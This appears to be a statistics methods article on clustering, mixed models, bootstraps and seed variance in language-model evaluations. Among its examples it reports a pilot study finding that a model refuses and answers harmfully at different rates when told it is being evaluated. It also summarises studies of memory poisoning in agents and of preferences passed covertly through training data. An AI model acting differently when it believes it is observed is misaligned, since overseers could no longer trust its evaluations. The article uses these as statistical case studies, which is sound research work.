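Samples often belong to items that belong to templates, documents or topics. Clustering standard errors by template requires no further correction for items, because the method allows any pattern of correlation within a template. Clustering by item alone would miss the correlation between items from the same template.

MacKinnon and colleagues explain that using clusters that are too small generally causes many false positives, while using clusters that are too large reduces statistical power and gives unreliable results when there are few clusters. One rule of thumb is to use the largest feasible clusters. A more cautious rule is to use the clustering level that gives the largest standard error. Both rules apply only to levels that suit the claim being tested.

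Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used two levels to test whether politically loaded wording shifts the opinions that ten models express. They first averaged the answers for each combination of topic and country, which gave 23 paired differences per test, and all 40 tests were significant. But the 23 combinations covered only ten topics, and the same topic in Britain and Australia is hardly two independent topics. When they clustered by topic instead, 38 of the 40 results remained significant. The p-value for one of the other two rose from 0.017 to 0.102. (The published p-values match a normal distribution. Using nine degrees of freedom instead would leave the same 38 significant.)

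Researchers can also cluster by the wrong variable without noticing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judge models' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, has items that share source documents. In an earlier version, the analysis script inferred each item's source from its name. For two of the four tasks, it treated every item as having its own source, so intervals labelled as clustered by source were clustered by item. Correcting the error changed no conclusion. Comparing the number of clusters with the known number of sources would reveal this kind of mistake.

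Bao and Srikumar (2026) clustered their results by template in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, which tested whether 14 language models share human illusions about time, such as the sense that an unfamiliar task takes longer than a routine one of equal length. Each item is a pair of short stories about events that lasted equally long, and the model chooses which event felt longer. A program filled the gaps in 122 templates with names, activities and events, and a language model paraphrased the resulting text. After filtering, 6,684 pairs from 115 templates remained, about 58 per template.

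Bao and Srikumar used the t-distribution for illusions with few templates. They don't give an ICC, but if it were 0.3, the 6,684 pairs would be worth about 370 independent ones. Generating more pairs from the same 115 templates could raise that to at most 383. Some of the effects are large enough to remain significant after almost any correction. For two of the five illusions, nearly all the models chose the predicted story at least 85% of the time.

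Even 115 may overstate the number of independent designs. The original library contained 62 long templates and 60 short ones, and most designs came in both lengths, so there may be only about 60 distinct designs. The words that fill the gaps in the templates also repeat. One group of 629 pairs contrasts a low-stakes activity with a high-stakes one, but uses only five such combinations of activities. If a model reacts strongly to one combination, that reaction affects about 126 of the 629 pairs, possibly across several templates.

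### Two kinds of cluster at once

Activities that recur across templates form a second kind of cluster that overlaps the first. Similarly, when many personas answer the same questions, two answers can be alike because they share a question or a persona. Clustering by only one of these ignores the similarity due to the other.

Two-way clustering allows for both. The researcher calculates the clustered variance three times and combines the results:

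variance = V(question) + V(persona) − V(question and persona)

The last term treats each combination of question and persona as a cluster. The formula subtracts it because the first two terms both count answers that share a question and a persona. Clustering only by this combination is a much weaker correction. If each persona answers each question once, every cluster contains a single answer and the correction does nothing. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the subtraction can occasionally produce a negative variance, and that the theory behind two-way clustering is less settled than the theory behind one-way clustering.

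Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also used two-way clustering in a part of their study where they told the models about the user. They combined political views, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 profiles and paired them with up to 116 survey questions, which gave between 273,000 and 313,000 answers per model. They estimated 22 effects for each of eight models. Two-way clustering made the standard errors 2.8 times as large in the median case. Of the 176 effects, 28 lost significance, including 18 effects of race, and one gained significance.

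The standard errors for political views grew most, by a factor of 8 to 19, though all 16 of those effects remained significant at p < 0.001. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attribute the increase to the limited number of profiles, since political views are constant within a profile. But race and gender are also constant within a profile, and their standard errors grew less. A more likely reason is that the effect of political views varies greatly from question to question. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the gap between liberal and conservative users has a margin of error of 0.13 points on a five-point scale when clustering by question alone. The unclustered margins for the effects of political views are about 0.01 points.

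In this case, simple averaging would have been nearly enough. For each question, a researcher could average the answers from the liberal profiles and from the conservative profiles, subtract one average from the other, and then test the 116 differences. This would ignore the variation between profiles, but with 900 profiles in each group, that variation adds little to the uncertainty.

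## Mixed models, the bootstrap and tests with few clusters

Averaging within clusters becomes awkward when clusters differ in size, when several models answer the same items, or when the researcher must adjust for another variable, such as prompt length. A mixed model can handle all three cases in one regression, but it controls false positives only if it allows the effect itself to vary between clusters.

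### A mixed model for yes-or-no answers

Regressions for yes-or-no outcomes usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a rate of 88% has log-odds of 2. For the test with eight security scenarios, a mixed model could be

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ × claim + uᵢ + vᵢ × claim

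where "claim" is 1 if the user claims to be a security professional and 0 otherwise, and i is the scenario.

- β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects. β₀ is the log-odds of refusal in a typical scenario without the claim, and β₁ is how much the claim changes them. The researcher tests β₁.
- uᵢ is a random intercept. It is the gap between scenario i and a typical scenario when there is no claim. Its variance plays the part of B in the earlier formulas.
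- vᵢ is a random slope. It is the gap between the claim's effect in scenario i and its typical effect. Its variance plays the part of T.

The regression assumes that the u and v values come from normal distributions, and it estimates the variances of those distributions.

If ten models answer the same scenarios, two answers can be alike because they share a scenario or because they share a model. The researcher can add a random intercept and slope for each model alongside those for each scenario. Statisticians call these effects crossed, because every scenario appears with every model. With only three models, it is better to treat the models as fixed effects and limit the claim to those three.

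Logistic mixed models usually assume that item effects are normally distributed on the log-odds scale. Language models often give the same answer to an item every time, which corresponds to log-odds of plus or minus infinity and fits this assumption poorly. A simple test on the item averages is therefore a useful check on the mixed model. If the two results disagree, a few extreme items may be the reason.

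### What happens without the random slope

A common shortcut is to include the random intercept and leave out the slope. Suppose c scenarios appear in both conditions, with m answers to each version. In a linear version of the model, which is easier to work out by hand, the intercept alone gives

estimated variance of the average change ≈ 2(W + T/4) / (c × m)

A mixed model without a random slope counts differences in the effect between scenarios as noise in individual answers, which should average out as answers are added. The estimated variance therefore shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the real variance, (T + 2W/m) / c, can't fall below T/c.

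The table applies these formulas to the earlier artificial case, which has an ICC of 0.3, a refusal rate of about 50% and an average effect of zero. It compares the naive test's false-positive rates in that case with those of a mixed model that has only a random intercept.

| Standard deviation of the effect across scenarios | Naive, 20 samples per version | Intercept only, 20 samples | Naive, 100 samples | Intercept only, 100 samples |
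|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 points | 3% | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 points | 6% | 12% | 23% | 31% |
| 20 points | 20% | 27% | 51% | 57% |

The mixed model with only a random intercept has a higher false positive rate than the naive test in every row where the effect varies between scenarios. The random intercept removes differences in refusal rates from the error, as pairing does, but the model doesn't account for differences in the effect. Adding a random slope brings the false positive rate back to about 5% in every row, if there are enough scenarios.

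In the security test, a model with only a random intercept would give a standard error of at most 1.1 points, when the real one is 4.7. Using a mixed model with a random intercept for each item therefore doesn't guarantee against pseudoreplication. The intercept is enough if each item appears in only one condition, because the effect then can't vary within an item and the model needs no random slope.

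### How much random structure to keep

Psychologists have argued about how many random slopes a mixed model needs. Barr, Levy and colleagues (*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, 2013) used simulations to argue for the fullest random-effects structure the experiment's design justifies, because models with only random intercepts produced too many false positives. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (*Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models*, 2017) replied that the fullest structure loses power when some of its terms hardly vary. In their simulations, keeping only the terms that the data supported raised power without adding false positives.

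In tests of language models, leaving out a necessary slope does more harm than including an unnecessary one. Leaving one out can push the false-positive rate past 30%, and the problem gets worse with every extra sample. If the effect doesn't vary at all, including a slope makes the minimum detectable effect about 5% larger with 20 scenarios and about 16% larger with eight. Barr and colleagues' advice is therefore the safer default for the effect under test. Matuschek and colleagues' advice makes sense for the rest of the model, such as slopes for control variables.

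Researchers can easily sample an AI model many times on each item, which also makes the slope easier to estimate than in psychology, where a person usually sees each item once. If the software still can't fit the full model, the researcher can use a paired t-test on the item averages, which automatically accounts for variation in the effect. Dropping the slope to make the software run would bring back the original error.

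### Generalised estimating equations

A generalised estimating equation (GEE) estimates an average effect without modelling the differences between clusters. The researcher assumes a simple pattern of correlation within clusters, fits the regression, and calculates a clustered standard error, which is valid with many clusters even if the assumed pattern is wrong. When the assumed correlation is zero, a GEE is an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors.

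A GEE and a logistic mixed model can estimate different effects from the same data. Suppose an AI model refuses one scenario 12% of the time and another 88% of the time, and a treatment raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 in both. The rates become 27% and 95%. The average rate rises from 50% to 61%, an increase of 0.45 in log-odds. A mixed model estimates the effect within a typical scenario, which is 1, while a GEE estimates the effect on the average rate, which is 0.45. Also reporting the change in percentage points (here 11 points) avoids the confusion.

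### Redrawing whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap measures uncertainty by building new datasets out of the old one.

1. Draw items at random from the original items, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. Some items will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Bring along every answer to each drawn item, in both conditions. An item drawn twice counts as two clusters.
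3. Recalculate the result.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval.

Redrawing individual answers instead would repeat the original mistake of treating them as unrelated. In the earlier example, a model refused four scenarios 5, 4, 1 and 0 times out of five. If we draw 20 answers at random, with replacement, from the pool of 20, the resulting refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.112, the same as the naive standard error, and the interval runs from 30% to 70%. This interval doesn't account for how much the refusal rate would vary with other scenarios.

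Redrawing whole scenarios gives a standard deviation of 0.206, which matches the clustered standard error before the correction for few clusters. The interval runs from 10% to 90%, which is much better but still about half as wide as the interval from the t-distribution, because four scenarios are too few for the bootstrap.

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, compares several versions of the bootstrap in a simulation where a model classifies inputs with a true accuracy of 70%. The table gives the results for 200 inputs with five answers each.

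| What the bootstrap redraws | Intervals that contain the true accuracy | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, keeping all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then answers within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one answer for each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, after reducing the five answers to the most common one | 0% | 8.9 points |

Redrawing answers within each input, as well as redrawing the inputs, counts the randomness of the answers almost twice, because the original answers already differ by chance. Taking a majority vote fails because it measures the accuracy of the majority answer instead of a single answer. With two possible labels and answers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

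The simulation had at least 100 inputs in every run and an ICC of only 0.025, so it doesn't test the bootstrap with few clusters. Indeed notes that Field and Welsh (2007), who used far fewer clusters, found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance.

### Why few clusters cause false positives

With few clusters, the basic clustered standard error is too small on average. It also varies a lot from one dataset to the next, so it is sometimes far too small. The multiplier of 1.96 accounts for neither problem. The next table shows the false-positive rate when clusters are the same size and their averages follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the multiplier to use once the standard error includes the correction for the number of clusters.

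| Clusters | False-positive rate with the basic formula and 1.96 | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 12.7 |
| 4 | 19% | 3.18 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 60 | 6% | 2.00 |

The multipliers come from t-distributions, as in the earlier example with four scenarios. If one cluster holds half the answers, the data behave as though there were fewer clusters than there are. Satterthwaite's method, which many statistics programs offer, estimates suitable degrees of freedom from the data.

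Bias-corrected standard errors, which software often labels CR2 and CR3, address the tendency of clustered standard errors to be too small when there are few clusters. CR2 enlarges the deviations in each cluster to offset that cluster's own pull on the estimate. CR3 is close to leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate moves. For the average over the four scenarios, leaving out one scenario at a time gives a standard error of 0.238, the same as averaging within each scenario first. These corrections matter most in regressions with unequal clusters, where multiplying the standard error by a single factor isn't enough.

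The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every artificial dataset. The researcher fits a regression with the effect under test set to zero and finds the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted values. To make each artificial dataset, the computer randomly keeps or reverses the signs of all the residuals in each cluster and adds the results to the fitted values. It then recalculates the test statistic for that dataset. The p-value is the share of these statistics that are at least as extreme as the real one.

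Permutation tests follow a similar logic with fewer assumptions. If each scenario appears in only one condition, the researcher shuffles the condition labels among whole scenarios. If each appears in both, the researcher reverses the sign of the change in randomly chosen scenarios. The eight security scenarios allow 256 combinations of signs, and 104 of them give an average change of at least 5 points in either direction. The p-value is 104/256, or 0.41, close to the t-test's 0.32. (For a claim about the average effect, reversing signs also assumes that the changes are spread symmetrically around zero.)

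Shuffling individual answers between conditions would give a tiny p-value, as the naive test did, because this shuffle tests only whether the treatment makes a difference in any of these eight scenarios.

### When no method can help

With very few scenarios, a permutation test can't produce a p-value below 0.05, whatever the data. Five paired scenarios allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With three scenarios in each condition, it is 0.10. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution, and three values are too few to check that assumption.

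Data with only one cluster per condition can't support a valid test of the difference between conditions. Suppose a tester fills one template with 200 names for the treatment and a different template with 200 names for the control. Any difference between the conditions might be a difference between the two templates, as with Hurlbert's two spots in the lake. A mixed model may still produce a p-value, but the data contain no information about how much templates vary.

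These methods also cannot correct for a biased choice of items, such as keeping only the scenarios that showed the effect in a trial run.

### Bayesian models and the coverage simulations

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers as a mixed model but starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values considered plausible before seeing the data. With few clusters, the prior keeps the estimated variation between clusters from falling to zero merely because the clusters in the study happened to agree. However, when there is little data, the prior strongly influences the result.

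Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue for this approach in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. They simulated tests with 100 known values of the model's true accuracy, generated 200 datasets for each value and sample size, and counted how often different intervals contained the true accuracy.

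Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions they contained it less often, partly because the formula gives an interval of zero width when the answers are all right or all wrong. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead, runs from 84% to 100%.

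For clustered questions, they drew each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) around the model's overall accuracy. A number d controls how much clusters differ, and the intraclass correlation is

ICC = 1 / (1 + d)

The tests had 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions. Only the Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage for every number of clusters. With few clusters, the clustered standard error and the bootstrap both gave coverage that was too low.

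The simulation's design makes the contrast look larger than it might be elsewhere. The clustered intervals used a multiplier of 1.96, which alone would lower coverage to about 60% with two clusters and 87% with six, as the table above shows. A t-distribution would have fixed part of the problem. Bowyer and colleagues tested t-intervals only for comparing two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but the intervals were over 100 points wide at the smallest sizes. They call such intervals useless, which is fair if the aim is an estimate, but the width is a reasonable warning that three questions are too few to support a conclusion.

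The Bayesian model also had an advantage because its priors matched the distributions that generated the data. Half of the simulated datasets had an ICC above 0.59, which is high but within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for AI agents. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall accuracy, the Bayesian intervals still did well. They didn't report changing the distribution of d, which is harder to guess with few clusters. Anyone who uses the method should therefore repeat the analysis with a different prior for d and report whether the conclusion changes.

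### What evalstats recommends for 15 to 100 items

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses intervals and tests automatically. Arawjo picked its defaults by running simulations on artificial scores and on small subsets of real benchmark results.

| Type of score | Interval for one average | Interval for a paired difference | Test of one paired difference |
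|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, from 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Rating scale | Logit-t | Bayesian (NIG) | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item in each direction to the items on which the two conditions disagree, so its width never reaches zero. The logit-t method calculates a t-interval in log-odds and converts it back to a proportion, so the result stays between 0 and 1. McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changed between conditions. The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size and compares the rank total of the increases with that of the decreases.

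Bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere in these simulations. For paired yes-or-no scores, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 items, so Arawjo advises against using it with fewer than that. This is consistent with Indeed's favourable results, which came from 100 to 400 inputs, moderate accuracy and several answers per input. The Bonett–Price interval also had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons, and it ran much faster.

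The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but this safeguard works only if users label the items correctly. Someone who enters 1,000 answers to 20 scenarios as 1,000 items will get the same false precision as with any other software. The package accepts repeated runs and has intervals for them, but Arawjo left validating those intervals to later work. Until then, a cautious user can average the answers to each item and treat the averages as continuous scores.

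Tests on a judge model's scores need a further correction. Researchers often check a judge against people, report high agreement and then run tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. A judge can score answers much as people do and still slightly favour one condition, and a test with enough answers will detect that bias.

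The package uses prediction-powered inference. People score a subset of the answers, and the software uses their scores to estimate the judge's error and correct both the result and its uncertainty. Nine tests corrected this way kept false positive rates close to 5% across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test. The method requires at least 15 human scores and 50 judged items, and the answers people score must be chosen at random, not because they were easiest to collect.

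### Beta mixtures for reliability over many attempts

Some claims are about repeated attempts, such as the chance that an agent completes a task 60 times in a row. The obvious estimate takes the success rate on each task, raises it to the 60th power and averages over tasks. With few trials per task, this estimate can be badly wrong. A task with a true success rate of 80% has a one-in-three chance of five successes in five trials. The estimate for that task would then be 100%, even though the real chance of 60 straight successes is practically zero.

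In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) instead estimate how success rates are distributed across all the tasks, using a mixture of one to four beta distributions. They then calculate the estimate for 60 attempts from this distribution rather than from each task's few trials. They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark combinations, comparing estimates from a few trials with results from 80 trials per task. With five trials per task, the average error at 60 attempts fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one group of mathematics tasks, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions.

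The benefit comes from extrapolation. Tironi and colleagues recommend calculating the result directly when each task has at least as many trials as the number of attempts being considered.

Their 95% confidence intervals, computed from five trials on each of 30 competition problems, contained the 80-trial result for all 20 models on all three measures. This was a fairly easy test because the intervals also allow for a different choice of problems, while the 80-trial result used the same 30. The intervals should therefore contain that result more than 95% of the time. They are 25 to 30 points wide, mostly because there are only 30 problems.

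The same method can treat wordings as the units and estimate how much a model's accuracy varies between them. It beat a comparable method on three benchmarks, though it does not account for all the wordings sharing the same questions.

### One contrast, several p-values

The choice of method can decide whether a small study's result is significant. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* describes its 20 items as a pilot. The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same requests framed as a safety evaluation, as a live user's message or as neither. Each item had two wordings and three framings, and the model answered each combination seven times, giving 42 answers per item. The table shows p-values for the same comparisons under different methods.

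| Comparison | Wilcoxon test on item averages | Logistic regression clustered by item | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, evaluation or neutral | 0.007 | 0.001 | – |
| Refusals, evaluation or live user | 0.141 | 0.199 | – |
| Harmful answers, evaluation or live user | 0.024 | 0.175 | – |
| Effect of further training on the response to evaluation framing, refusals | – | 0.050 | 0.062 |
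| The same effect, harmful answers | – | 0.025 | 0.18 |

The results are fairly stable for refusals but not for harmful answers, because harmful answers were rare and came from few items. The rate of harmful answers was 3.6% under evaluation framing and 7.1% with a live user. Only six items differed between the two framings, all in the same direction. One item produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers in the whole test.

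The Wilcoxon test gives weight to the six items changing in the same direction, while the regression depends heavily on the item with 29 harmful answers. Even the Wilcoxon p-value is slightly too low, because an exact version of the test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/64, or 0.031, with six changes. The study's pre-registered main analysis was the clustered regression, but its headline result came from the Wilcoxon test, on the grounds that clustered standard errors are unreliable with 20 items. That reason is sound, but readers should know that the planned analysis was not significant.

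The study kept its p-value of 0.025 for the effect of training on harmful answers. It attributed the bootstrap's p-value of 0.18 to resamples with almost no harmful answers, which gave unstable standard errors. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, which supports its direction in these data. But because the result depends on so few items, collecting new ones would help more than trying another method.

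Two further checks gave weaker evidence than their results suggest. A Bayesian mixed model put the probability that training changed the effect in the stated direction at over 99.9% for both outcomes, but it included random intercepts for items and no random slopes. The study also repeated two comparisons on the seven items whose wordings matched most closely. This test treated 98 sets of answers as independent and gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.019, but the paper acknowledges that it is too lenient.

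### Matching the method to the data

Researchers can avoid choosing the most favourable p-value by naming one method before they collect the data. The cluster counts in the table are rough guides, and they refer to units that are independent for the claim being tested, not to the model's individual answers.

| Data | Number of clusters | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Same items in both conditions, several answers to each | 15 or more | Average within each item, then a paired t-test |
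| Same items in both conditions, several answers to each | 6 to 14 | The same t-test, checked by reversing signs, with the result for every item |
| Different items in each condition | 4 to 20 per condition | t-test on item averages, checked by permuting whole items |
| Unequal clusters, or other variables to adjust for | 50 or more | GEE, or a mixed model with a random slope if clusters appear in both conditions |
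| Unequal clusters, or other variables to adjust for | 10 to 50 | Bias-corrected standard error with fewer degrees of freedom, or wild cluster bootstrap |
| Many models answering the same items, for a claim about both | 20 or more items and 10 or more models of separate origin | Mixed model with crossed intercepts and slopes |
| One yes-or-no answer per independent item | 15 to 100 | Wilson interval for one rate, Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference |
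| Clustered answers with a rate near 0% or 100% | Up to about 50 | Bayesian hierarchical model, repeated with a second prior |
| A measure with no simple formula for its standard error | 100 or more | Cluster bootstrap |
| Success over more attempts than the test included | 30 or more tasks | Beta mixture |
| Any comparison | Fewer than 6 pairs, or fewer than 4 per condition | Description of these clusters only, or more clusters |

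## Testing a training method when only a few models were trained

For a claim such as "fine-tuning on this data makes models behave worse", the independent unit is the trained model. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset.) Many studies train only one model per condition, because each additional model requires another training run.

Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a model on suspect data and another on harmless data, then collects 10,000 answers from each. The answers measure the gap between these two models very precisely, but part of that gap is due to chance in training. Let R be the variance in scores between runs of one method, V the variance of single answers, N the number of answers per model and s the number of models per condition. For a fixed set of questions,

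variance of the difference between conditions = 2 × (R + V/N) / s

More answers shrink only V/N, and with one model per condition the team can't even estimate R.

If scores are around 20% and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, two equally good methods will typically differ by 3.4 points when one model is trained with each. In a test that treats each of a model's 10,000 answers as a separate data point, any gap above 1.1 points is significant, so the test gives a false positive about 75% of the time. With 100,000 answers per model, the false positive rate rises to about 92%.

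### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

A training seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of new weights and usually the order of the examples. An evaluation seed sets the random choices made when a finished model answers questions, so changing it only gives new samples from the same model.

"Averaged over five seeds" can refer to training seeds or evaluation seeds, and readers need to know which. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) train models on lightly corrected versions of the models' own failed attempts. They average most results over three training seeds and report the spread due to training seeds separately from the spread due to evaluation seeds.

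Scores can vary much more between training seeds than between repeated evaluations of one model. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could improve by training on its own answers. In one method, the model answers each training problem eight times and then trains on the answers that agree with the majority. They ran this method with three training seeds and tested each model on 60 competition mathematics problems, with 128 answers per problem. Repeated evaluations of the untrained model scored between 17.5% and 18.0%, while the three trained models scored 21.3%, 16.3% and 18.6%.

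A test that counts every answer as a separate data point gives a p-value of about 0.0000003 for the first model's gain of 3.3 points, and about 0.01 for the second model's loss of 1.5 points. Two teams with one training run each could have published opposite findings, both statistically significant. Each finding would have been correct for that team's model on those 60 problems, but would not have been good evidence about the method.

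Fixing the evaluation seed doesn't remove evaluation noise either. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice on 200 other problems, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Judged by one answer per problem, the model solved six problems only in the second test and nine only in the first, which could be mistaken for an effect of training. Much of this variation came from the server processing simultaneous requests together. In a further test, sending requests one at a time cut the share of changed results from 8% to 2%.

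### A comparison that reversed between seeds

Xu and colleagues also compared majority voting with STaR, a method that trains the model on its own answers that match the known solution. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right in about half or more of 128 attempts. They added a buffer zone around this threshold so that small fluctuations didn't count as changes. The table shows how many of the same 175 problems each model gained and lost.

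| Training seed | STaR, gained and lost | Lost per problem gained | Majority vote, gained and lost | Lost per problem gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 and 19 | 0.70 | 20 and 11 | 0.55 |
| Second | 23 and 17 | 0.74 | 19 and 29 | 1.53 |
| Third | 22 and 10 | 0.45 | 18 and 24 | 1.33 |

On the first seed, majority voting seems to do less damage than STaR. On the other two seeds, majority voting destroys more than it creates, which STaR doesn't do on any of the three seeds.

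When the counts from the second and third seeds are added together, a standard test favors STaR with a p-value of 0.0076. Xu and colleagues calculated this p-value but drew no conclusions from it, because the test treats 162 gains and losses as independent when they come from only four models. A t-test on all six models, using the share of each model's changes that were losses, gives a p-value of about 0.24. The reversal therefore isn't good evidence for STaR, though it does show that the first seed alone was a poor guide to majority voting.

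A third method used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. All three runs on the competition problems collapsed into endless repetition, one after the first round of training, one after the second and one after the third. Any single run would have been enough to see the collapse, but not to see that its timing varied between runs.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

Repeating a training run measures only the random variation from factors that change between runs. If every run uses the same fine-tuning data, the repeats can't measure how much the results depend on that dataset.

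van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, studied a strange effect in which a model passes on a preference through unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love, say, pandas, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of them and asked it for its favourite animal. The comparison student learned from sequences by a teacher with no such instruction.

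Each preference had five students, trained from different seeds, which is more than most studies have. But all five learned from the same 10,000 sequences, so the spread between them shows how much results vary when training is repeated on that dataset. Another 10,000 sequences from the same teacher might carry the preference more strongly or more weakly, and the error bars don't include that variation.

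Giving each student its own dataset would capture chance variation from both the data and the seed without any extra training runs. The team couldn't tell how much of the spread came from each, but it wouldn't need to know that to make a claim about the method. Separating the two would require several seeds on each of several datasets. In the self-training experiments, each model wrote its own training answers, so a new seed also changed those answers while the training problems stayed the same.

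The size of the effect depended heavily on the base model, the model that fine-tuning starts from. van der Weijden and colleagues found large effects in Qwen2.5-7B, smaller ones in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. In one Qwen experiment, the comparison students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the students of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. No number of extra Qwen seeds would have shown that the effect nearly disappears in Ministral. Three base models are enough to show that the effect isn't universal, but too few to explain which models it barely affects.

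The result also depended on which animal the teacher preferred. Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the comparison students to name those animals. Testing only pandas would not have revealed this, however many seeds and datasets were used.

A study's claim determines whether it needs new training seeds, datasets or base models. A company that will always use one base model and one dataset needs only new training seeds, but a study claiming that a *type* of data makes language models in general behave worse needs several datasets of that type and several base models.

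### Intervals from three and five seeds

With several models per condition, each model contributes one score, averaged over the same questions, and those scores give a t-interval for the average over runs. The majority-vote models' scores changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points on the competition problems.

1. The average change is 0.8 points.
2. The standard deviation of the three changes is 2.4 points.
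3. The standard error is 2.4/√3, or 1.4 points.
4. Three models leave two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30 and the margin of error is 6.0 points.

The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 6.8, despite about 23,000 answers from the trained models.

If five models had given the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would be 2.4/√5, or 1.1 points. The multiplier would be 2.78 and the margin 3.0 points, half the margin with three models. The smaller multiplier contributes more to this improvement than the smaller standard error does, so adding two models helps more than the usual square-root rule predicts.

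Three seeds are enough to detect a very large effect. Xu and colleagues also trained three models on solutions from a stronger model, and these improved by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. The confidence interval for their average improvement runs from 11.0 to 18.0 points. The interval for their advantage over the majority-vote models runs from about 9 to 19 points, even though the estimate for majority voting is so imprecise.

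The next table shows what a comparison of two methods can detect. It assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that both methods have the same standard deviation between runs.

| Models per condition | Margin of error, in standard deviations | Effect detected with 80% power, in standard deviations | The same effect if the standard deviation is 2.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 points |
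| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 points |

With three models, the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors gives a detectable effect of 2.3 standard deviations. This is too low because the rule ignores the larger multiplier needed for so few models.

As with three scenarios, three models are too few to check the assumption of a normal distribution, and a permutation test needs at least four models per condition to reach a p-value below 0.05. The standard deviation estimated from three models is also very uncertain. An estimate of 2.4 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.3 to 15, so it's a weak basis for planning the next study.

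Many papers report the average over three seeds plus or minus one standard error, as Deshmukh and colleagues do for their main results. That range contains the true average only about 58% of the time. A 95% interval from three seeds extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average.

The interval applies to new training runs but not to new questions. Generalizing to both requires something like the crossed mixed model described earlier, and far more than three models.

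### When three seeds hide the variation

With only a few seeds, the variation between seeds can look negligible. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. It studied AI agents that answer questions from a memory and write their answers back into it. If the memory starts with false records, the agent may copy them until they dominate.

This study tested five existing models on each topic and did not train any. A "seed" selected the topic and the false statement planted in the memory. The statistical problem is still the same as with training runs, because many observations share the topic and false statement that one seed selected.

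| Source of variance | With 3 seeds | With 9 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between seeds | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Differences between models | 94.4% | 14.2% |
| Everything else | 3.6% | 17.0% |

With three seeds, the choice of model appeared to explain nearly everything. Six more seeds showed that the topic mattered most. All five models ended with a mostly false memory on four of the nine topics and a mostly true one on the other five. The intraclass correlation within a seed was 0.69, which for five models gives a design effect of 3.75, so the 45 runs provided about as much information as 12 independent runs. Chen and colleagues concluded that they should have used their budget for more seeds instead of more models.

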